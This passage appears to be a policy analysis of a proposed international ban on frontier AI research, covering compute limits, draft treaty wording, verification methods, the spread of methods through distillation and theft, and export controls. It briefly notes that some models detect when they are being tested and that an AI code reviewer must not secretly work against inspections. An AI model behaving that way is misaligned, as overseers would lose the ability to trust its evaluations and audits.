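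Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute limits research less than many economists would expect. Their estimates come from industries such as manufacturing, where the elasticity is often around 0.7. At that value, the formula above implies that unlimited labour could speed up research only about fivefold or sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because brilliant AI researchers could design better experiments, shrink them and stop the useless ones early. More efficient methods also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson prefers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, but calls the article a rough research note.

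Davidson's best evidence is that progress did not slow down over ten years in which researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Such experiments became rarer because the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The work on LSTMs and transformers weakens this argument. If existing methods became more valuable just because training runs grew, measured efficiency could have kept rising even while a shortage of large experiments was slowing the discovery of new ideas.

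Researchers tend to see compute as the main limit. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.9 in the formula above. The sample was very small, and the interviewers found participants through their own professional networks.

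The interviews also suggest that small experiments mostly take time to program, so more labour would speed them up a great deal, while large ones mostly take time to run. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents doing small research projects got no better results on H100s than on slower chips, because they were weak at designing experiments. A research ban would therefore affect small experiments most, since labour is their main limit, but these are also the easiest to hide. Large experiments are easier to limit by restricting chips.

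AIs doing research would also use chips that their experiments need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A project with few chips might therefore never reach 100 times today's research labour.

AI companies could do a lot to settle how much computing power AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

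## What a ban on AI research would prohibit, and how breaches could be detected

Researchers can test many ideas on a few chips that inspectors may never find, so a ban on research has to rely mainly on law. It must define which work is illegal and give governments some way to detect violations. The most detailed attempt to write such a ban is Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which exists in two versions.

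### The wording of Article VIII

The broader version is *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. It restricts five kinds of research:

- Better methods for creating frontier models, if they make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The definitions in *Article II* on the same website count network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data as such methods. They leave out anything that does not change a trained model's weights, such as writing better prompts.
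- Methods for training a model across many locations or on ordinary consumer hardware.
- Kinds of AI other than machine learning.
- Better ways of manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions on chips and distributed training help keep inspections effective. More efficient chips use less power for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to conceal, and distributed training could bypass monitored buildings altogether. The list also includes other kinds of AI, partly because Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to switch to methods it did not cover.

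Scher and colleagues' later text is narrower. It drops the separate category for other kinds of AI, which are now covered only if they would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification. A new training method is covered only if it would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to get there. The text also expressly permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. These changes would exempt much harmless research, but someone would have to decide what counts as significant or dramatic.

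An international Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Controlled research would be allowed, but governments would monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out banned research, and countries could not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues include so many forms of assistance because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and they want all three governments to be responsible. Neither version of the treaty specifies which research would be controlled and which banned, so a researcher could not tell from the text alone whether a project would need supervision or be a crime.

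The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and revise it as the technology changes. In an emergency, the head of the international agency could move the boundary immediately for 30 days. After that, under *Article III* on the website, the change would need a majority on a council of 15 countries. The later text gives the decision to a council that starts with only two members, the United States and China, either of which could veto the change. The emergency power makes sense, since one discovery could suddenly make small clusters dangerous, but it also means a project could become illegal a week after it starts.

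### Three borderline cases

Suppose an engineer writes a faster inference kernel, a small program that performs one of the calculations needed to run a finished model, and the model now answers 30% faster. The kernel makes AI more efficient to use, which the website's version of the treaty mentions. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is probably not a method for creating models under the treaty's definition. However, developers also run a model many times during post-training, and a faster kernel speeds up that work.

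The later text would probably allow the kernel, because a 30% saving is hardly dramatic. However, Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban needs to cover better algorithms for inference as well as training. A test based on size also misses gradual progress. Ten separate 30% improvements, each of which might be allowed, multiply to a nearly 14-fold gain.

In the second case, researchers study how to make a model more honest and discover that their method also helps it learn more from each example. The website's version would restrict this work because it has no exception for safety research. Under the later text, whether the work is restricted depends on how large the improvement is. Officials can exempt training runs under that text for purposes such as safety evaluations, but the exemption covers the use of compute, not the study of new methods. The sensible choice would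 be to treat the study as controlled research.

But the researchers may learn about the improvement only after the experiment. For such cases, *Article IX* on the website requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. It does not specify how a government would contain an idea that a whole research group already knows.

The third case is a university paper on a new network design, tested on a small model. The website's version restricts the paper if the design improves capability or efficiency at all. The later text restricts it only if the gain is large. A small test may not reveal that, since the transformer's advantage grew in larger runs. The exception for specific applications would not make the paper's status clear either, because "Attention Is All You Need" first presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages.

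Even if the university could publish the design, developers could not immediately use it in a large model. Under the later text, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. This gives officials a second chance to catch a design they wrongly judged harmless. It also keeps harmless designs out of larger models until they are added to the list.

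### Why safety research is hard to separate

The honesty study is a typical case. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. Learning from human feedback is a well-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into useful commercial assistants. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate the safety value of their work, because the safety label would let them continue. The AI Futures Project also notes that a company knows far more about its own research than a regulator does.

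The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish the results and code of their mandatory safety research. Auditors would mainly check that each company had published everything, rather than whether the work was really about safety. A company could still use the compute for this research to improve its models, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

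The share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if a company used all of it for capabilities. Companies could withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that revealed a model's design. Safety researchers could ask independent auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have full access to the records and would ensure that any progress on capabilities became public. The share would rise to perhaps 25% once the rules were producing useful safety research without too much progress on capabilities.

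One drawback is that published methods reach everybody, including foreign competitors and covert projects. Companies may also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and so study models that differ from the ones they use. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used on them directly, doubling the 5% that companies are allowed.

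The group also describes a more conventional scheme, which it considers competitive. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much any by-product would help the company's own models. This would keep secrets safer, but it would again be difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart.

The AI Futures Project recommends that an international agreement make all AI research public. That would make violations easier to spot and reduce the reward for inventing better methods. The policy fits Plan A, in which AI development continues under supervision, but it would be a poor fit for the long halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, because every published improvement would also help hidden projects.

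### Who might break the ban

Article IX splits enforcement between national agencies and international inspectors. Each country would have an agency that knows the researchers whose work is close to what is banned, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. International inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives more detail and considers three kinds of violator.

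The most dangerous potential violator is a government with a secret programme, good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. Established AI companies are also very capable, but the authorities know who they are and most of them obey the law. The remaining group is academics and other researchers with few resources, some of whom might continue their work out of conviction. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a quite different approach to AI.

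Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight are for uncovering covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models, methods and data. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as having national leaders announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Within each group, Scher ranks the mechanisms by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

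Whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding covert projects. An engineer in a secret laboratory could contact a confidential channel run by the international agency or by another government. Scher and colleagues' draft would require countries to protect the engineer and the engineer's family from retaliation and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements would not apply. Scher also suggests paying informants, as does the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

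After a tip, the agency would still need evidence. A country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council approved, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accusing and the accused country would have to accept the members of the inspection team, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year.

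The later text requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The website's version requires only a majority of the 15 council members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse an inspection requested by another member, though no member has ever requested one.

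Intelligence agencies could begin by monitoring the communications of people and organisations they already know, checking financial records for chip rentals or unusual hiring, and talking to researchers and people close to them. Finding an unknown project is harder. Agencies would first work out who has the skills and resources for banned research, then look for signs that these people are doing it, as they have done with secret weapons programmes. AI research leaves fewer traces than those programmes did, because only its chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint.

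Some violators might reveal themselves, because researchers who oppose the ban on principle may publish their results or organise meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could search AI papers in the same way. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that human sources such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be ready in less than a year. They describe these sources as adding confidence that no secret project exists, not as proving it.

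Searches could help provide evidence of a suspected breach. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so searching their files and computers under a warrant could show what they had been working on. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such warrants. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own researchers and for foreign officials to search wherever they liked.

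Companies that have declared themselves can be checked much more closely. In an automated code review, an AI system would read all their research and production code, and perhaps their experiment logs and internal documents. It would flag anything that looked like banned research, such as a new training algorithm, and give inspectors only the information they needed to investigate. This could protect trade secrets better than letting foreign inspectors read everything. But the inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed all the code, and the system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not secretly working against the inspection. It would also have to judge the same borderline cases as a human official.

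Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 FLOP would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only approved methods, and either side could refuse permission. During the run, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the training if the model showed worrying abilities.

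An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done banned research, even if the research took place elsewhere. A project that made a discovery on a small hidden cluster would want a much larger cluster to train a model with it, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore considers reviewing code especially valuable. However, it cannot stop a project from using its discovery on chips that inspectors have not found.

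The next table summarises what these methods could do against each kind of violator. The ratings are rough judgements based on how the methods work, and do not come from Scher.

| Method | Secret state programme | Known AI company | Small independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if an insider comes forward | Yes | Perhaps, but few people know |
| Intelligence gathering | Sometimes | Yes | Mainly if the group publishes or recruits |
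| Automated code review | No | Yes | No, unless it is under monitoring |
| Review of large training runs | Only on monitored chips | Yes | Only on monitored chips |

Two other ways to detect breaches would become more important as AI systems do more of the research. Companies could scan their models' inputs and outputs for signs of banned research. Many already scan for other prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covers everything would be much harder. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods do not explain. An unexplained improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities reliably and some models can detect when they are being tested.

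### The gap left by small data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for any of these methods. These centres could run both the experiments and the AI systems that plan them. As AI systems take over the work of human experts, there will also be fewer potential whistleblowers.

Inspectors have a much better chance of finding large sites. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest several ways to look for undeclared sites. Suppliers have records of cooling systems and other specialised equipment, satellites can photograph buildings and measure their heat, and local news or social media may mention construction. Inspectors could also check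 known data centres for hidden rooms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think a well-hidden site with good security would still be hard to find with these methods.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious than Scher and colleagues about whether large sites could be detected. It concludes that nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 H100s, or even 100,000, although the larger site would be difficult to conceal. Production records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The paper can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and it expects that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of these may have ordinary owners, but a million chips would be enough for 125,000 clusters of eight, and eight chips were enough for many of the past innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

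Random inspections are a possible answer, and simple probability shows where they work. If inspectors visit a fraction p of all possible sites in a year, and a project uses k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If inspectors visited 2% of sites at random and always recognised hidden chips, they would have an 87% chance of finding a project spread over 100 sites, but only a 2% chance of finding one at a single site. Random inspections could therefore expose a large training run spread over many buildings. They would rarely find a single small laboratory, and much of the research needs nothing larger.

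*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers how many random inspections it would take to catch a covert training run. The target is to find the run within two years, because hidden compute loses its value over time. A research laboratory may produce ideas sooner than that, and the ideas remain useful after inspectors close the laboratory.

Barnett points out that governments unwilling to open their military data centres may be equally unwilling to show inspectors their classified research. This is a problem even if they have no secret AI programme, because their rivals cannot confirm that. Reviewing large training runs limits what a hidden laboratory can do with its discoveries, but this protection weakens as methods improve.

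No inspection system can prove that there are no hidden laboratories, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year is a similar political choice.

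*Detection of dark compute* also treats the target as mainly political and relates it to how a possible violator weighs risks and rewards. A moderate chance of being caught might deter a company, which has a business to lose, but a government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military superiority might accept a much higher one.

Good evidence also matters because the penalties could be severe enough for a false accusation to start a serious conflict. According to the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, a country would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the violation were confirmed, the country could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI chips. As a last resort, other countries could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence.

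### Surveillance, misuse and lost research

A government could use many of these powers against its critics. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks of secret information and the suppression of legitimate research. The danger varies a great deal by mechanism. A confidential channel for whistleblowers intrudes on hardly anyone, while recording everything researchers do on their work computers, or making them work in secure rooms without their phones, is far more invasive.

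Article IX shows how easily such monitoring can expand. The website's version would let inspectors track the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research. The later text mentions only their employment, but it still covers people in neighbouring fields, who may never have done anything illegal.

Lie detectors would be a particularly poor basis for accusing anyone. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would fund research into better lie detectors and thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But the investigation itself may harm an innocent researcher.

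Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the agreement, but argue that an unrestricted race is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is more persuasive to readers who think it likely that somebody will soon build a superintelligence and be able to control it. Even those who accept it should choose the least intrusive mechanism that works.

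They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control by several countries and more openness about how governments use the powers. They would also let a researcher's home country oversee interviews by foreign inspectors. This could protect the researcher from mistreatment, but it could also let a repressive government intimidate the researcher, so the confidential channels would matter most in countries with such governments.

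Scher prefers automated checks that involve a human only when something looks wrong. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors may be able to monitor human researchers less but would have to monitor the chips much more closely.

Rules that require a lot of judgement are especially easy to misuse. The AI Futures Project points out that an official assessing how risky each company is could treat a disfavoured company harshly, and that bias would be difficult to prove. A fixed limit on compute applies to everybody, and a corrupt exception is easier to notice. A ban on "significant" improvements has the same problem as the risk assessments, since an official could find one company's work significant and ignore similar work at another.

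Inspections also create opportunities for spying. Daley argues that the information needed to check compliance can reveal how a laboratory works, how reliable a country's data centres are and which of them its military uses. Better analysis may increase this risk by letting a rival learn more from the same records, including those it stored years earlier. Countries may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about their compliance and leads their rivals to ask for even more access.

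To slow this cycle, Daley wants inspection systems that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. Engineers would test how much other information leaks out, inspectors would keep records only for a limited time, and the inspected country could check how they had handled its data. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement that includes a hostile government.

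The loss of legitimate research is harder to measure. Scher and colleagues hope that the harm outside AI will be negligible, but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Researchers whose work is close to what is banned would probably avoid some legal projects because they could not be sure the rules allowed them. This would probably affect doctoral students more than large companies, because students usually can't pay lawyers to check.

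Scher suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their plans before they begin and their results before they publish. Reviewing plans would be difficult because nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. Similar reviews of medical experiments are slow, though Scher expects that automation could make such reviews much faster. Submitting a plan would give honest researchers some protection, since the authorities would be at fault if they approved a project that later turned out to be restricted. Researchers who deliberately avoided review would find it much harder to claim that a violation was an accident.

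## How new methods reach other developers, and how far secrecy slows this

Stopping research at one company or in one country achieves little if competitors already have the results or can soon get them. They can read about a method, download a model that uses it, hire the people who developed it, steal it, train on another model's outputs, or work it out for themselves.

### Six routes

The simplest way for a new method to reach other developers is publication. Training with 8-bit numbers passed from Graphcore to Microsoft's researchers and on to DeepSeek in about two years, and each group published what it had done. A ban on publishing would stop most papers like these, but it would not withdraw the ones already published. It would also make little difference to companies that already keep their best methods secret.

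Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities at once and can study its design, though usually not its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with a full account of the data. Other developers can also train their own models on the released model's outputs, and the original developer has no account to block. A licensing law could stop the next release. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the risk of misuse irreversible once a model with dangerous abilities is released. An American law might also conflict with the Constitution, because *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

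Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper all eventually left Google, most of them for start-ups, though one later returned. A company can sue over stolen documents, but California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Tracking researchers' jobs, as Article IX would, could help inspectors notice a new team forming. Only a ban on changing employers or moving abroad would stop knowledge from spreading this way, and it would restrict thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

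Theft can transfer everything at once, including records of failed experiments that never appear in papers. Good security is the only restriction that helps against theft, because nobody can recover stolen copies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) cites a 2024 RAND report for the view that leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies are far from that level of security, and suggests that an American slowdown could even lengthen the US lead if companies used the time to improve it.

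In distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't need to know the stronger model's methods. The stronger model's owner can refuse suspicious customers, but it can't prevent distillation completely while it sells access to the model. A limit on the capability of the leading models would also limit what followers could distil.

Of the ways a new method can reach other developers, independent rediscovery is the hardest to prevent. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length. It kept the details of the method secret but said publicly that reinforcement learning was behind the improvement, so its competitors knew roughly what to try. In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published similar methods of their own within days of each other. To prevent such rediscovery, a government would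 have to restrict the research or stop companies from revealing that something new works.

### What a secret method is worth

If secret methods matter a lot, some companies' models should do much better than others that used the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then used a regression, a statistical method, to attribute the differences in scores to training compute, release date and developer, with the remainder attributed to the individual model.

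More compute helps a lot. By their estimate, ten times as much would take a model from a score of 50% to about 69%.

The release date captures progress that all developers share. Matching a late-2024 model using early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. However, all of this gain had appeared by the middle period of the sample, which ended in June 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to progress per year.

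The differences between developers are larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft, the largest gap, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek. But "secret sauce" here covers anything that makes a developer more efficient, including better data and the use of stronger models as teachers. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained on large amounts of text written by other models, so some of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from distillation rather than from a secret method.

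Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of these models were built for special purposes, which would affect their scores on a general test. Still, a company with reliable secret methods would probably get more consistent results.

Secrets seem to matter much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The newer model used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. In their analysis, compute accounts for 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's.

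Methods matter more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company secrets contributed about equally to the drop. The 50-fold figure may be too high, because the most efficient model in the comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and its compute figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

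These results suggest that someone with few chips who stole a leading company's methods could not build a frontier model, but might still be able to build a good small one much more cheaply. That is a problem for an agreement that tries to keep everybody below a fixed level, because a hidden project has few chips and gains the most from efficient methods. A cap on training compute would also make secrets more valuable to law-abiding companies, which could no longer get ahead by training on more chips.

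The evidence has several weaknesses. It depends mainly on one test, although a second test, of difficult mathematics, gave broadly similar results. Most of the 809 models are variants of 211 base models, so there were far fewer independent training runs than models. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's estimate. If the true amount were a tenth of that, compute would account for about 85% of the improvement since Llama 2 in the same regression, instead of more than 100%. Leaving out the models with such estimates did not change the main conclusion.

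The sample also ends just as reasoning models were becoming common. Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten in their data because they could not measure how much compute these models use while answering. With them included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale. Finally, if some methods help more in larger runs, as the transformer seems to, the regression may count part of their contribution as an effect of compute.

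### How far behind the followers are

One measure of how well developers keep their methods secret is how long followers take to match the leaders. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind the leading models is also a reasonable guide to China's lag.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score. Epoch AI and Mozilla have made similar comparisons of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI, whose figures appear in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, have estimated the lag in cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated tests with public questions from those with private ones.

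| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder | Cybersecurity, AISI's estimate for 2026 | 4–7 months |
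| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The best Chinese open model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown since because no better open model has replaced it. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests understate how far behind the followers are, perhaps because the followers' developers train on similar questions. All these estimates also exclude unreleased models, which may put the leading companies further ahead.

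Secrecy can explain only part of the lag, because Chinese companies also have less compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If Chinese companies can stay within a few months of the frontier with so much less compute, American secrecy probably doesn't delay them for long.

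### What happens if the leader stops

The lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which may differ from the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The difference arises because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. After a halt there would be no new American models or methods to learn from, so Chinese companies would have to do more of the work themselves. If they needed 12 months to make four to eight months' worth of American progress, they would be moving at between a third and two thirds of the American pace.

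The AI Futures Project gives this as a judgement, without a calculation, but we can check it roughly using Parrack's analysis. There, 3.5 times as much compute lets the leading American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If China needs 1.9 months for each month of American progress, it would take 8 to 15 months to catch up. Losing access to new American models could lengthen this, while pooling the compute of several Chinese companies could shorten it.

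The catch-up time also depends on which activities a pause stops. In the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, American companies might have to spend all their compute on serving customers. Chinese companies could then keep distilling the existing models and perhaps come close to matching them. Taking the models offline would slow China more, but American companies would lose most of their income. If China stole the weights, the American lead could disappear almost immediately.

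### Export controls on weights

The US government tried to keep model weights from spreading through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and, according to the US Government Accountability Office, the weights of the most advanced models. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the control on weights applied to closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. Open-weight models did not need a licence, however capable they were.

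Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it planned to withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. The control on weights remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which concentrates on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s of compute. Because the government never enforced the control on weights, nobody knows how well it would have worked.

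In June 2026 the government briefly tried something much stricter. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even one inside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode showed that a government can quickly cut off access to a model that runs on a company's own servers, though in this case every American customer lost access too.

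Khawam argues that controls have to act before weights become public. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Measures against distillation

Distillation has received much more attention. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Their joint advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

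Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in pre-training, but post-training needs far less data and its quality matters more. Some of the agencies' details are puzzling. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

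The agencies want American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the stolen data less useful, but a company that suspected the wrong customer would secretly give an honest user worse answers.

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Such measures work only against people who use the model directly. Chinese companies can also buy records of other people's conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to stop. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026),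 in a joint report with the House committee on China, says American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The government has done less. Zhou reports that by mid-October it had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. It is unclear how much listing a company would achieve. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list when it released what a US standards agency called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

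Congress is considering at least two bills. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that this would give American companies more time to make their models safe. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a separate bill would have a standards agency write guidance for companies on distillation attacks. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

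An agreement that held both countries to the same level of capability would remove much of the reason for this dispute, but hidden projects could still distil whatever models remained in use. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow all of today's models to stay in use.

### Whether to keep research secret or make it public

Governments that wanted to slow followers would keep new methods secret, but inspectors' work would be easier if all research were public. When every company has legitimate trade secrets, an unfamiliar method in its code might come from banned research or might be something it invented years ago. If companies had to publish everything, any unpublished method would be suspicious.

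The AI Futures Project favours making all research public only under an agreement with China. If the United States slowed down alone, the group would require companies to publish their safety research but not the rest, because publishing the rest would help China while the United States got nothing in return. The group says this choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. If they would, secrecy would make inspections harder and protect little of a lead.

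Publication could help a hidden project a lot. In a year, 16 H100s provide about a twentieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. If published methods made the project ten times as efficient, that year of computing would be equivalent to half of R1's training run. With the full 61-fold difference that Mertens and colleagues found between developers, it would be equivalent to three times R1's run, although a project probably couldn't gain all of that from reading papers.

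As a compromise, companies could register their existing methods confidentially with the inspectors, who could then recognise new ones. This would keep the methods from the public, but officials from a rival country might still learn a lot unless automated systems did most of the checking.

Governments could also decide for each method whether to keep it secret. Methods that help only in very large training runs would be fairly safe to publish as long as inspectors could find large clusters, while methods that make small runs more efficient would be better kept secret. However, governments could not always tell from small tests which kind a new method was.

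## What earlier restrictions on code and research achieved

Governments have tried several times to stop people from exporting software, publishing discoveries or working on dangerous subjects. None of these restrictions closely resembles the proposed ban on AI research, but six past cases give some idea of what such a ban could achieve. Their success depended heavily on whether people who wanted to get round the rules needed a scarce material or only information, and whether they could do the work in another country.

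### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, or from the Commerce Department after President Clinton moved licensing there in December 1996. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, which strong encryption would have prevented.

The rules covered much more than sales abroad. "Export" included posting a program where foreigners could download it, or showing it to a foreigner inside the United States, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

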